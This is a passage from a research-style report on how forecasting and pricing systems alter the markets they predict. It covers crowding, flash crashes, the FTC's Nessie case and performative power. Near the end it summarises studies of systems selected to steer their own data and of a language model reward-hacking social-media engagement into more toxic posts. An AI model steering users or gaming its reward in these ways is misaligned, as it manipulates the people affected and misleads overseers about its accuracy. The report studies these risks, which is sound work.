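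Two states also passed laws in October 2025. California's law covers shared pricing algorithms that draw on competitors' data, in every industry. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. New York's law covers housing, and prohibits software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends rents to them.

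These rules all concern data, software or agreements that competitors share. They apply well to rent-setting software, but they don't cover two shops that each fit a demand curve to their own sales. Those shops exchange no data, may use different suppliers and have agreed to nothing. Antitrust law does not prohibit high prices alone. The airline's error also falls outside these rules, and it mainly hurts the airline, since many passengers pay less.

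Competition law also largely fails to cover learned punishment. Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy usually targets explicit agreements, and that their simulated sellers neither communicated nor were told to collude. A company that deliberately designed software to draw competitors into higher prices would be easier to pursue, as in the US case over Amazon's Project Nessie, which a later section covers.

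Limits on using competitors' data could even encourage the two-shop error. The simplest way for a landlord to comply is to use a model trained only on its own rents and vacancies, and such a model doesn't account for rivals' rents. Landlords can reduce this risk by including competitors' publicly advertised rents, which the proposed RealPage settlement would allow, or by varying their own rents at random.

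Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a company's pricing software and test it in a simulated market. An investigator could cut one seller's price and see whether the other sellers' software has learned to punish price cuts. Software that misestimates demand would pass this test because it doesn't punish them. To detect that error, the investigator would also have to check whether the price cut raised the seller's profit and whether the software had predicted that it would.

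## Trading models: price impact and crowding

Price impact is the effect of a trader's own orders on prices, and many traders plan their orders around it. This planning gives little protection against crowding, in which many participants act on the same or similar signals at once.

### Why a large order moves the price

A stock exchange keeps a list of current offers to buy and sell, called the order book. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 shares at $50.00, another 1,000 at $50.02 and another 1,000 at $50.04. A fund that wants 3,000 shares immediately has to pay all three prices. New sellers may soon bring the price back down. But other traders may suspect that the buyer knows something and keep their own prices higher for longer.

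Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, built a model of this suspicion. An insider knows what a share will be worth, noise traders buy and sell at random, and market makers fill everyone's orders. The market makers see only the total order, so they cannot tell the insider's purchases from the noise. They set

price = expected value + b × total order.

The response slope b is steeper when insiders know more, and shallower when there is more noise trading to hide them.

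Suppose the market expects a share to be worth $50, the insider knows it is worth $52, and every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by 10 cents. If we ignore the noise traders, buying 20,000 shares raises the price to $52 and leaves no profit. Buying 10,000 raises it to $51 and earns $10,000, the most the insider can make. In a later summary, Kyle (2023) describes this as trading half the quantity that would put all the information into the price. An insider who can trade repeatedly spreads the purchases over time.

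### The square-root law

In Kyle's model, an order twice as large moves the price twice as far. In real markets, impact grows only with roughly the square root of order size:

price change = c × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume).

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price move, and c is a constant. Traders usually split a large order into many small ones, and the formula applies to the whole large order.

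Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law on every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They estimated the exponent separately for 2,299 combinations of stock and period. It averaged 0.489, and their simulations showed that a true value of 0.5 would produce the same average. The constant c averaged 0.842.

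If an order moves the price in proportion to the square root of the number of shares traded so far, the average extra cost per share is two-thirds of the final price change.

| | 50,000 shares | 450,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Share of daily volume | 1% | 9% |
| Final price change | 8.4 cents | 25.3 cents |
| Average extra cost per share | 5.6 cents | 16.8 cents |
| Total extra cost | $2,800 | $76,000 |

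The larger order is nine times the size, moves the price three times as far and costs 27 times as much. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that the share will settle 20 cents higher whatever the fund does. A test on past prices would show a $90,000 profit on the larger order, but after price impact the fund makes about $14,000. The most profitable order is about 280,000 shares, which earns about $19,000.

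Earlier studies disagreed about the exponent. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) cites estimates of about 0.5 for Madrid and 0.7 for London. According to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), the law holds only when an order is a small enough share of trading and traders execute it neither very fast nor very slowly.

A fund may buy because it correctly expects a price to rise, so a rise during the purchase doesn't prove that the purchase caused it. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) uses Tokyo data to argue that impact is mechanical, meaning that the trading itself causes it. It finds that even the small pieces of a large order follow the square-root law once the market has had time to absorb them. This evidence is useful, but weaker than evidence from an experiment with random orders would be.

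### Putting the trader's own effect into the plan

A trader who sells a large holding quickly pushes the price down. Selling slowly reduces that cost, but the price may fall for other reasons in the meantime. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, developed a method for balancing the two. They divide price impact into a temporary part, which depends on the speed of trading and soon disappears, and a permanent part, which lasts at least until the order is complete. Their method then chooses the schedule that minimises

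expected cost + risk aversion × variance of the cost.

In their test case, a trader has five days to sell 1 million shares at $50 each, in a stock that trades 5 million shares a day. Their formulas give these results:

| Schedule | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sell everything on day 1 | $2.56 million | None in the model |
| Sell faster at first | $0.91 million | $0.60 million |
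| Sell 200,000 shares a day | $0.66 million | $1.04 million |

The middle schedule is the best one for the assumed risk aversion. It sells about 458,000 shares on the first day, then 252,000, 142,000, 86,000 and 62,000 over the next four days. It costs about $250,000 more on average than selling equal amounts each day, but the result is much more predictable.

The Almgren and Chriss method accounts for the trader's own effect on prices before choosing an action, as a search for a performative optimum does. It was published two decades before machine learning researchers began to study performative prediction. Trading has modelled such effects longer than any other field in this report where software acts on its own forecasts.

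The method needs an estimate of price impact, which passive data cannot provide. Almgren, Thum and colleagues (2005), in *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact*, therefore estimated it from 29,509 orders that Citigroup carried out in large American stocks. They found that temporary impact grows with the speed of trading to the power of 0.6, and rejected a square-root relationship. They estimated that buying 10% of a day's volume in IBM would cost 0.32% on average if completed in a tenth of a trading day, and 0.18% if spread over half a day.

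The model explained less than 1% of the variation in results between orders, because ordinary price movements are much larger than the impact of a typical order. A trader can therefore learn almost nothing about impact from a single order. The clients also chose when to trade, so the estimates may include some price moves that the clients correctly predicted rather than caused.

### When many small traders act alike

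Suppose nine funds each buy 50,000 shares of the stock in the earlier example on the same day. Each fund's impact model predicts a price change of 8.4 cents. Together they buy 450,000 shares, so the price rises by about 25 cents.

Using different software doesn't prevent crowding. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) gives the example of two funds that use different kinds of model but similar prices and company reports. If both buy the same shares after good news and sell them after losses, the market receives the same orders as it would from two copies of one model. To measure crowding, a regulator would need to compare holdings and trades, because counting different models could be misleading.

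Schmitt's theorem shows how much crowding it takes to reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a signal predicts that a share will rise by 1%, and on average this is correct if nobody trades on it. One model forecasts the full 1%, while a cautious one forecasts a quarter of it, 0.25%. Once traders adopt a model, their orders work against its forecast:

actual rise = signal − γ × α × forecast.

Here γ is the crowding coefficient, which measures how strongly the orders reduce the rise, and α is the level of adoption. The response slope b is −γα. The table leaves out random noise, which affects both models equally.

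| γα | Actual rise, full forecast | Error | Actual rise, cautious forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 1% | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 0.3 | 0.925% | 0.675 |
| 0.6 | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.85% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.75% | 0.5 |

The two models are equally accurate when γα is 0.6, and the cautious one is more accurate above that. In Schmitt's illustration γ is 1.35, so the ranking reverses when adoption reaches about 0.44. This value of γ is an assumption and does not come from market data.

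Neither model is the best choice in a crowded market. When γα is 0.6, a forecast of 0.625% is exactly right, because the resulting orders remove 0.375 percentage points of the rise. Retraining would settle on this forecast, since the response slope is between −1 and 1. The danger in Schmitt's example is therefore greatest when traders choose a model on passive data and don't update it, or when γα is above 1 and retraining doesn't settle.

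### How return predictors weaken after publication

Financial economists have published many return predictors, which are characteristics of companies or shares that help forecast which shares will do well. Once a predictor is published, other traders can use it to decide what to buy. Suppose a predictor correctly identifies a $100 share that will be worth $110 in a year. If readers of the study buy it until it costs $106, the forecast of $110 can still come true, but new buyers earn less than 4% instead of 10%.

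A predictor can also weaken because it was partly a fluke. Researchers who test hundreds of characteristics will find some that worked in the past only by chance. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff separated the effect of chance from the effect of readers' trading for 97 published predictors, using the delay between the end of each study's data and its publication. Any predictability that was due to chance should disappear as soon as the original data end, while trading by readers should mostly begin after publication.

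Returns from the predictors were 26% lower after the original studies' data ended and 58% lower after publication. An annual return of 10% in the original study would fall to 7.4% in the first period and 4.2% in the second. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop as the most that flukes could explain, and attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to trading by people who knew about the research.

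Two other results support their interpretation. Predictors' returns fell less in shares that were risky to hold or hard to trade, where competition should be weaker. McLean and Pontiff also found that the returns of a newly published predictor began to move more closely with those of other published predictors, as they would if the same investors traded on all of them.

It is still uncertain how much of the fall in predictors' performance comes from flukes and how much from trading. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (Falck, Rej and Thesmar, 2021) studied the fall in predictors' Sharpe ratios, which measure average return relative to its variability. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the differences between predictors, and the fall was five percentage points larger for each later year of publication. Falck and colleagues say this pattern fits both explanations. Investors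 may have put more money into the newer predictors, and researchers may have tested more characteristics and found more flukes.

More recent evidence on investment strategies gives less support to crowding as an explanation for falling returns. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) used the number of similar strategies launched in the same year as a measure of crowding, and found no direct effect on the average fall in returns. Returns fell most for strategies launched after their category had done unusually well. But the number of launches is a crude measure, because it doesn't show how much money each strategy attracted.

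### A signal that crowding may sustain

Trend followers buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Their orders push the price further in the same direction, which strengthens the signal for the next trend follower, so more traders following a signal could make it more profitable, at least for a time. Kurth, Eisler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* that this self-fulfilling loop is a major reason trends exist in futures markets, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something at a later date.

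They studied about 100 futures contracts from 1995 to 2025. The Sharpe ratio of their fastest trend signal was 0.84 before 2009 and 0.12 afterwards. The drop was concentrated in contracts whose tick, the smallest step by which a price can change, is small relative to daily volatility. Sharpe ratios fell from about 0.8 to zero for these contracts, but only from about 1.4 to between 1.0 and 1.2 for large-tick contracts.

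Kurth and colleagues attribute the difference to changes among market makers. After the 2008 financial crisis, high-frequency firms, which trade in fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions, took over much of the market making. They tend to withdraw their offers when they detect a long run of orders in one direction. Because small-tick contracts have few orders waiting at each price, these withdrawals made fast trend following expensive. Trend followers probably then stopped trading those contracts aggressively, so their orders no longer kept the trends going.

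Kurth and colleagues reject the simplest alternative explanation, that too much money entered the strategy and trading costs consumed the profits. The money in trend-following funds peaked in 2022, long after the profits had vanished, and they estimate that such costs would lower the Sharpe ratio by only about 0.1. Even in a test that left out trading costs and let the simulated fund trade a day sooner, the fast signals earned almost nothing after 2008, so the signals themselves had weakened.

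Their own explanation remains an inference. They estimated trend followers' trades from a formula instead of observing them, and they accept that trends have other causes, such as news that spreads slowly. They also estimate that trend followers make up only about 0.9% of daily volume in a typical contract. For that share of volume, the square-root law with Sato and Kanazawa's constant gives an impact of about 8% of a normal day's price move. Orders in the same direction over many days could have a larger total impact, but the study doesn't measure how much of a trend they create.

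### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Crowding can also turn an ordinary fall in prices into a crash. In the 1980s, many American pension funds used portfolio insurance, a set of rules for selling shares or stock index futures as the market fell. Suppose a fund has $100 million, wants to keep at least $80 million, and holds shares worth three times the difference between its total value and $80 million. It starts with $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If shares fall by 10%, its shares are worth $54 million and the whole fund is worth $94 million. Under its rule it should now hold 3 × $14 million = $42 million in shares, so it sells $12 million.

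The rule is sensible for one small fund. If many funds follow it, their sales lower the price and trigger further sales. The presidential task force that investigated the crash, led by Nicholas Brady, reported in 1988 that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. The market fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October 1987. The task force estimated that the rules then required at least $12 billion of sales, but that the funds had sold less than $4 billion by the weekend. Other traders knew that more selling was coming and had reason to sell first.

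On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day, according to the task force. The timing and scale of these sales make it likely that portfolio insurance deepened the crash.

Automated trading may not have caused most of the fall in share prices in October 1987. In *The International Crash of October 1987*, the economist Richard Roll found that prices fell that month in all 23 countries he examined, including countries with little or no automated trading. Investors everywhere may have been reacting to the same worries, or to the fall in New York itself.

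The funds' selling rules were private and did not reveal how many investors planned to sell, so each fund could assume that it would find buyers. The economist Sanford Grossman identified this problem, which better forecasting by each fund would not have solved. If the funds had bought options as insurance instead, heavy demand would have raised option prices, showing everyone how many investors planned to sell.

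### Quantitative funds in August 2007

The losses of August 2007 are a clearer example of crowding because they were concentrated in one type of fund. Quantitative equity funds used models to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against, to protect themselves from movements in the whole market. In the week of 6 August, several had record losses, although the American stock market ended the week slightly higher.

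In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy similar to the funds', because they could not see the funds' actual holdings. The strategy buys shares that have just done badly and bets against those that have just done well. It lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. Funds that had borrowed to enlarge their positions would have lost several times as much.

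Khandani and Lo proposed this sequence:

1. At least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere.
2. Its sales lowered the prices of the shares it owned. Its purchases, which closed its bets against other shares, raised the prices of those.
3. Other funds had similar positions, so they lost money although nothing had changed at the companies involved.
4. Some of these funds reduced their own positions to limit the risk, which caused further losses for the rest.

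Friday's rebound supports this account. Temporary price impact would reverse once the selling stopped, but prices would have had little reason to reverse so soon if the losses had come from bad news about the companies. In a later paper using records of individual trades, Khandani and Lo found signs that funds had begun to reduce these positions in July and that market makers began to withdraw on 8 August.

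The main weakness is that nobody has publicly identified the fund that started the selling, and the evidence comes from simulated portfolios. Even so, the episode is strong evidence that a strategy's risk depends on who else uses it. Schmitt cites it as the standard real example of similar strategies failing together. The episode doesn't test the ranking-inversion theorem, which concerns forecast accuracy, not forced sales.

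### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent in minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. In a joint report that September, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) attributed the crash to one large order in a market where traders were already nervous.

At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. According to regulators, high-frequency firms bought some of the contracts, then began selling them, often to one another. This trading increased the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. As other buyers withdrew, the E-mini fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. The exchange then paused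 E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

The algorithm accounted poorly for its own impact. It treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but some of that volume came from traders reselling the contracts it had just sold them. It finished selling in about 20 minutes, while an earlier order of the same size had taken the firm more than five hours. A schedule like Almgren and Chriss's would at least have included the cost of selling so quickly.

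The exchange's owner, CME Group, disputed the importance of the order, which made up only about 1.3% of the E-mini contracts traded that day. If a normal daily move was 1.5%, the square-root law predicts that such an order would move the price by about 0.15%, far less than the actual fall. This suggests that most of the fall came from how other traders responded, but it doesn't rule out a larger role for the algorithm, because the law describes orders carried out at normal speed in calm conditions. The regulators' own figures also show that the algorithm sold more than half of its contracts after the price had started to recover.

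*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined trading records for individual accounts in the E-mini market. It concluded that high-frequency firms did not start the crash and traded much as they had on the days before. This behaviour did little harm on a calm day but made prices less stable when a large seller was present. In 2015, US authorities accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he did not intend to carry out.

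The records show who traded and when, but not how far prices would have fallen without the large order. They support the view that several automated systems amplified one another's effects, but not that one algorithm caused the whole crash.

### Option prices that moved towards a formula

A widely used model can also make markets behave more as it describes. An option is the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, called the strike price, within a certain time. The Black–Scholes formula, published in 1973, calculates an option's value from the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened the same year.

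Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied the exchange's history in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003). Option prices at first differed substantially from the formula's values. Traders then began to carry printed sheets of these values, buying options that looked cheap and selling those that looked expensive. These trades pushed prices towards the formula, and by the late 1970s prices matched it closely. The model "made itself true", in De Unánue and Sobrino's summary of the argument in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026).

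MacKenzie later distinguished three levels of influence. People may simply use a model, its use may change what they do, or its use may make the world more like the model. Only the last is self-fulfilling, and it is the hardest to establish. Prices might have approached the formula anyway as traders gained experience. Trading also became cheaper and easier in those years, which made the formula's assumptions more realistic. MacKenzie and Millo include such changes in their explanation, so the history does not isolate the effect of the sheets.

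If the formula were exactly right, options on the same share with the same time left until expiry would all imply the same volatility. This was roughly true of index options before October 1987. Afterwards, options that protect against a large fall became much more expensive than the formula implied, and have generally remained so.

Portfolio insurance may have contributed to this change. It used the same mathematics to imitate an option by trading shares or futures. This works only if the fund can keep trading without moving the price much, and the crash showed that this assumption could fail when many funds relied on it. Using the theory may therefore have made its prices more accurate at first and later helped make them less accurate.

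### A model of performative market making

Sociologists and historians have produced most of the work on such effects in finance. Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, describe their paper as the first mathematical model of them for financial markets. They assume that prices drift towards a reference valuation, the value implied by the models that most traders use:

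expected price change = pull × (reference valuation − price).

If the price is $100, the reference valuation is $102 and the pull is 0.1 a minute, the price should rise by 20 cents in the first minute and 18 cents in the next. The reference affects the price because traders act on it, whether or not it is correct.

Market makers can create this drift without trying to forecast anything. A market maker who has bought more shares than planned lowers its prices to attract buyers. In the standard model, the reduction is

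risk aversion × surplus shares × volatility² × time left.

With the paper's values of 0.5 for risk aversion, 0.4 for volatility and 10 units of time left, one surplus share lowers the market maker's valuation by 80 cents. If most market makers use this rule and have surplus shares, the market price drifts down. A trader who knows the rule can sell first and buy back later.

Kleitsikas and colleagues simulated this situation 1,000 times for each setting. Their market maker, which allowed for the drift, earned more than the standard one when the pull exceeded about 4. The standard market maker did worse as the pull grew, because it was based on a model in which prices moved at random.

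The paper also derives a stable strategy, which remains the best response to the prices it produces. This strategy multiplies the standard price reduction by

(eˣ − 1) / x, where x = pull × time left.

When x is 1, the reduction is about 1.7 times the standard one. When x is 10, it is about 2,200 times the standard one, so one surplus share would lower the valuation by more than $1,700. In the simulations, x starts at 10 when the pull is 1, and the pull goes up to 20. The stable strategy is therefore implausible as a description of markets with feedback that strong.

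The paper doesn't use market data, so it doesn't show how large the pull is in any real market. Measuring it would require records of market makers' surplus shares and a way to separate the drift caused by their pricing rules from price changes they merely anticipated.

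## Systems that gain by moving the market

A fund that pushes up a share's price while buying it moves the market by accident, and usually pays more as a result. Other systems gain from moving their market. A shop's software might raise a price because it predicts that competitors will follow, or a model might become more accurate because its forecasts have made customers more predictable. The difference lies in how a company selects the system's behaviour. If it keeps the models or actions that get the best results in use, it rewards effects on the market that improve those results, whether or not anyone intends this.

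### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's loss in use into two parts. Let φ be the parameters of the model now in use and θ those of its replacement. Then

loss of θ in use = loss of θ on φ's data + (loss of θ on its own data − loss of θ on φ's data).

The first part measures how well the new model fits present conditions, and reducing it is learning. The part in brackets measures how much the loss changes because the new model changes the data, and making it negative is steering.

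The coin whose bias depends on the forecast gives figures for both parts.

| Change of model | Old model's loss | New model on existing tosses | New model on its own tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining once (θ from 0.2 to 0.24) | 0.1940 | 0.1924 | 0.1886 |
| Stable point to optimum (θ from 0.25 to 0.333) | 0.1875 | 0.1944 | 0.1833 |

In the first row, the developer fits the existing tosses better, which lowers the loss by 0.0016. Deploying the new model makes the coin more predictable and lowers the loss by another 0.0038. About 70% of the improvement therefore comes from steering, although the developer was only trying to learn.

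In the second row, the new model fits the existing tosses worse, which adds 0.0069 to the loss, but steering then removes 0.0111.

A video service can likewise earn more either by learning what its viewers like or by changing their tastes to something more profitable. Its revenue figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these effects.

### How far a firm can steer

A firm can steer people only if they respond to what its system does. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed a measure of this ability. Each change a firm could make to its algorithm would move participants' data, such as the prices they pay or the links they click, by some average distance. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages.

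Suppose a property website could update its valuations in two ways. One would move sale prices by an average of $1,000, and the other by an average of $4,000. The website's performative power over sale prices is the larger of the two, $4,000. Movements in opposite directions do not cancel out. If the second update raised half of the prices by $4,000 and lowered the other half by $4,000, the average price would stay the same, but the website's power would still be $4,000.

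In economics, a price taker is too small to affect the market price, while a price maker can change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw the same distinction for prediction. A firm with no performative power can only learn. A firm with some may also gain by steering, but by at most a constant times its power. The actual gain may be smaller, since some of the ways the firm can change people's behaviour may not improve its accuracy.

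Competition also affects performative power much as it affects market power. In a simple model in which people can change their data at a cost, a monopoly has the most power, because people will spend up to the full value of the service to keep using it. A firm has less power when people have alternatives and more when it personalises its predictions. Two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have none, just as two sellers of identical goods can compete their profits down to zero. Real services are rarely interchangeable, so a second firm will usually reduce this power without eliminating it.

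Regulators normally begin a competition case by defining the market and estimating the firm's share of it. That is difficult for a search engine, which charges its users nothing and serves websites and advertisers too. Measuring performative power requires choosing which changes and outcomes to examine, but not defining the market. An experiment that tests one change gives a lower limit on the firm's power, because a different change might have a larger effect.

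In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran such an experiment on online search. They built a browser extension called PowerMeter, which sometimes rearranged volunteers' search results at random before displaying them, for example by swapping the first two. This imitated an update to the search engine's algorithm without the company's help. Because the changes were random, differences in clicks could not come from the first result being more relevant.

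The researchers analysed tens of thousands of clicks. On Google, moving the top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42% on average. The loss was larger when advertisements and shopping boxes pushed the result further down the page.

Their case study was the European Commission's investigation of Google's comparison shopping service. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes the case as the setting for a first blueprint for measuring performative power. The Commission had fined Google in 2017 for favouring that service over rivals in its search results. The experiment supports the claim that a result's position alone moves a large share of traffic. It measured clicks, not purchases or prices, and the volunteers may not have searched like other people. It also could not show whether users would leave a search engine that kept its results in a worse order for months.

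### Project Nessie

In part of a lawsuit against Amazon, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, alleges that the company steered market prices for profit. The FTC claims that Amazon built software, which it called Project Nessie, to predict when other online shops would copy a price rise, then raised its prices where they were likely to do so. No court has decided whether this account is accurate.

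According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon began in the early 2010s by testing whether other shops' pricing software followed its own prices. It found that when it raised a price, the software in many cases matched the increase. Nessie used these findings to estimate, for each product, the chance that the shop with the lowest price would follow an increase. If that shop did follow, Amazon kept the higher price.

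A shop that did not follow immediately would undercut Amazon for a time. According to the complaint, Amazon accepted this risk if other shops followed at least 20% of the time. Suppose Amazon sells 100 units a day at $10 and each costs it $6, for a daily profit of $400. At $11, it sells 88 units if its competitor follows and 78 if not, for profits of $440 and $390. It gains $40 or loses $10, so raising the price increases its average profit if the competitor follows more than 20% of the time.

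Nessie was therefore forecasting Amazon's effect on the market. The early tests mattered because records from a period of constant prices could not have provided that forecast. If other shops' software automatically matched Amazon's prices, a price rise by Amazon was enough to raise theirs too, even if the shops had agreed to nothing and did not know about Nessie.

The complaint gives these figures for the scale of the project:

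- In April 2018, customers bought more than 8 million items at prices set by Nessie, for a total of almost $194 million.
- Nessie increased Amazon's profit by $363 million in 2015 and $334 million in 2018, although the higher prices reduced the number of items sold.
- By Amazon's own calculations, the extra profit from 2016 to 2018 came to more than $1 billion.

These profit figures depend on an estimate of what Amazon would have earned without Nessie. The project's history could help check that estimate. Amazon limited and rotated the products that Nessie priced, so an analyst could compare other shops' prices for a product when Nessie was pricing it and when it was not. Amazon also turned the whole project on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, but comparing those periods is less reliable because Amazon usually paused Nessie for the Christmas season and its Prime Day sale,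 when prices and demand change anyway.

The extra profit also leaves out what shoppers overpaid at the shops that followed. The FTC argues that the total cost to shoppers is therefore likely far higher.

Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. Its spokesman, Tim Doyle, told Fortune (2023) that the tool was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices down to unsustainable levels, and that it ran for a few years on a subset of products. Automatic matching can have that effect because two shops trying to match or beat each other's prices can drive a price below cost. Doyle also said Amazon had stopped using Nessie several years earlier (Insurance Journal, 2023).

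The FTC alleges that Amazon was already making a profit on the products whose prices Nessie raised, which records should be able to confirm or refute. If the allegation is true, preventing unsustainable prices would not explain the increases. The FTC also disputes that the project is over for good. It says that Amazon paused Nessie in 2019 because of regulatory scrutiny, and that a senior executive asked in January 2022 about turning on "our old friend Nessie, perhaps with some new targeting logic".

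The FTC brought its claim over Nessie under a law against unfair methods of competition, which does not require an agreement between competitors. The case also covers Amazon's treatment of sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere. Fortune (2024) reported in October that Judge John Chun had let the FTC's lawsuit proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims. New Jersey and Pennsylvania tried to revive their claims over what Law360 calls the "price hike project", but the judge dismissed those claims permanently in March 2025.

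MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025) reports that the trial is due to start on 29 March 2027. The judge will decide the case without a jury and will consider remedies separately if Amazon loses. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that a related trial in California may start later than planned, so the two sides have since argued over whether to keep the March date. Rhodes's *Price Fixing* (2026) reports that each side answered the other's main pretrial requests on 25 November 2026, with replies due on 23 December. The requests could still narrow the claims that reach trial. Rhodes's account of the filings concerns Amazon's rules for sellers, so it is unclear how large a part Nessie will play.

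### An incentive that nobody intended

According to the FTC, Amazon's engineers set out to move other shops' prices. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) asks whether a system could come to shift its own data without its developers intending it. The paper argues that models often already have an opportunity to score better by making their data easier to predict. Whether a model does so depends on how its developers train it.

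Ordinary retraining treats each new set of data as fixed. It may steer by accident, as in the first row of the coin table, but it does not select models for their effect on later data. Other training methods can select for this effect. In population-based training, a developer trains many copies of a system at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with duplicates of the best. A copy that has shifted its data in a helpful direction performs better, so it is more likely to be kept.

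To test for this, the researchers built a simple environment with two actions, "cooperate" and "defect". Cooperating lowers the current reward but raises the next one by more. For example, if cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds one point at the next step, a system that always cooperates earns half a point more per step than one that always defects. The researchers set each system to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should learn to defect. If it learns to cooperate instead, the training method has rewarded it for changing its future conditions.

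Systems trained individually by a standard method learned to defect. With population-based training, many learned to cooperate if the population was large and copies were replaced often. Each copy's own training still favoured defecting, but the replacements favoured copies that cooperated.

Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used by the simulated sellers that learned to keep prices high, also failed the test in three of five runs. In those runs, the system kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, although it too was set to ignore future rewards. A likely reason is that it tends to repeat the action it currently estimates to be best, so most of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher.

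The researchers also simulated a news website whose readers' interests and loyalty changed with the articles they saw. The model's task was to predict clicks. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed the readers more.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves the copies between separate environments after every step. A copy that improves its environment then leaves the benefit to another copy, so the replacements no longer favour it. This worked in the tests but would be harder to use in a national housing or share market, because a company has no second one to move its models to. It could rotate models between cities, but the remedy would weaken if a model's effect spread from one city to the next.

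These experiments show that a training method can create an incentive to steer even when each system ignores the future. A system can acquire this incentive through selection alone, without planning or understanding anything. The experiments do not show that any commercial forecasting system has acquired it. The researchers designed the simple environment so that changing it would be rewarded, and their readers were simulated.

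A company can create the same kind of selection without special software. Suppose a lender tries ten credit models in ten cities for a year and keeps the one with the lowest loss. If the cities are otherwise alike, the winner may be the model that predicts its borrowers best or the one that made them easiest to predict. In the coin example, keeping the model with the lowest loss would select the optimum over the stable point, even though nobody asked for a model that changes the coin.

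Later work found a related effect in a model that received no further training. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) had a language model write social media posts and revise them in response to simulated engagement. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite this as a case where feedback rewards harmful outputs and accuracy tests do not reveal the harm.

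### Scoring rules that reward influence

The rule used to score forecasts can itself reward forecasters for influencing the outcome. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe, but only if the forecast does not affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* that when the forecast does affect the event, the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from the probability the forecaster would believe once the forecast is public. In their simulations, the gap was often well above 5 to 10 percentage points.

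The coin example already contains such a gap. With squared error, the best-scoring forecast is 83.3%, and heads then comes up 76.7% of the time. For an event with two possible outcomes, the size of the gap follows from a short formula. Let G(p) be the average score of a forecaster who reports p when the true chance is p. Unless the best-scoring forecast is 0% or 100%, it satisfies

forecast − actual chance = b × G′ / G″.

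Here b is the response slope. G′ is the slope of the curve G and measures the reward for moving the chance. G″ is the curvature of G and sets the penalty for a wrong forecast. For squared error, G′/G″ is p − 0.5, so the gap in the coin example is 0.2 × 0.333, or 6.7 percentage points. The gap disappears when p is 50%, because a small move in either direction then barely changes how predictable the coin is.

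Choosing a scoring rule with a very small G′/G″ would bring the best forecast closer to the actual chance, according to the formula. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K for every forecast. With K = 10, the best forecast in the coin example is 77.5% and the actual chance is 75.5%, a gap of two percentage points. A larger K shrinks the gap. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that rules of this kind can bring the best forecast as close as desired to a correct one, as long as the forecast's influence is limited.

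The remedy works only for events with two possible outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no scoring rule can do the same for three or more, so it would not cover a forecast of whether a price will rise, fall or stay the same. The remedy also penalizes errors very unevenly. With K = 10, a small error lowers the score about 3,000 times as much near 90% as near 10%, so a forecaster has little reason to take care over unlikely events.

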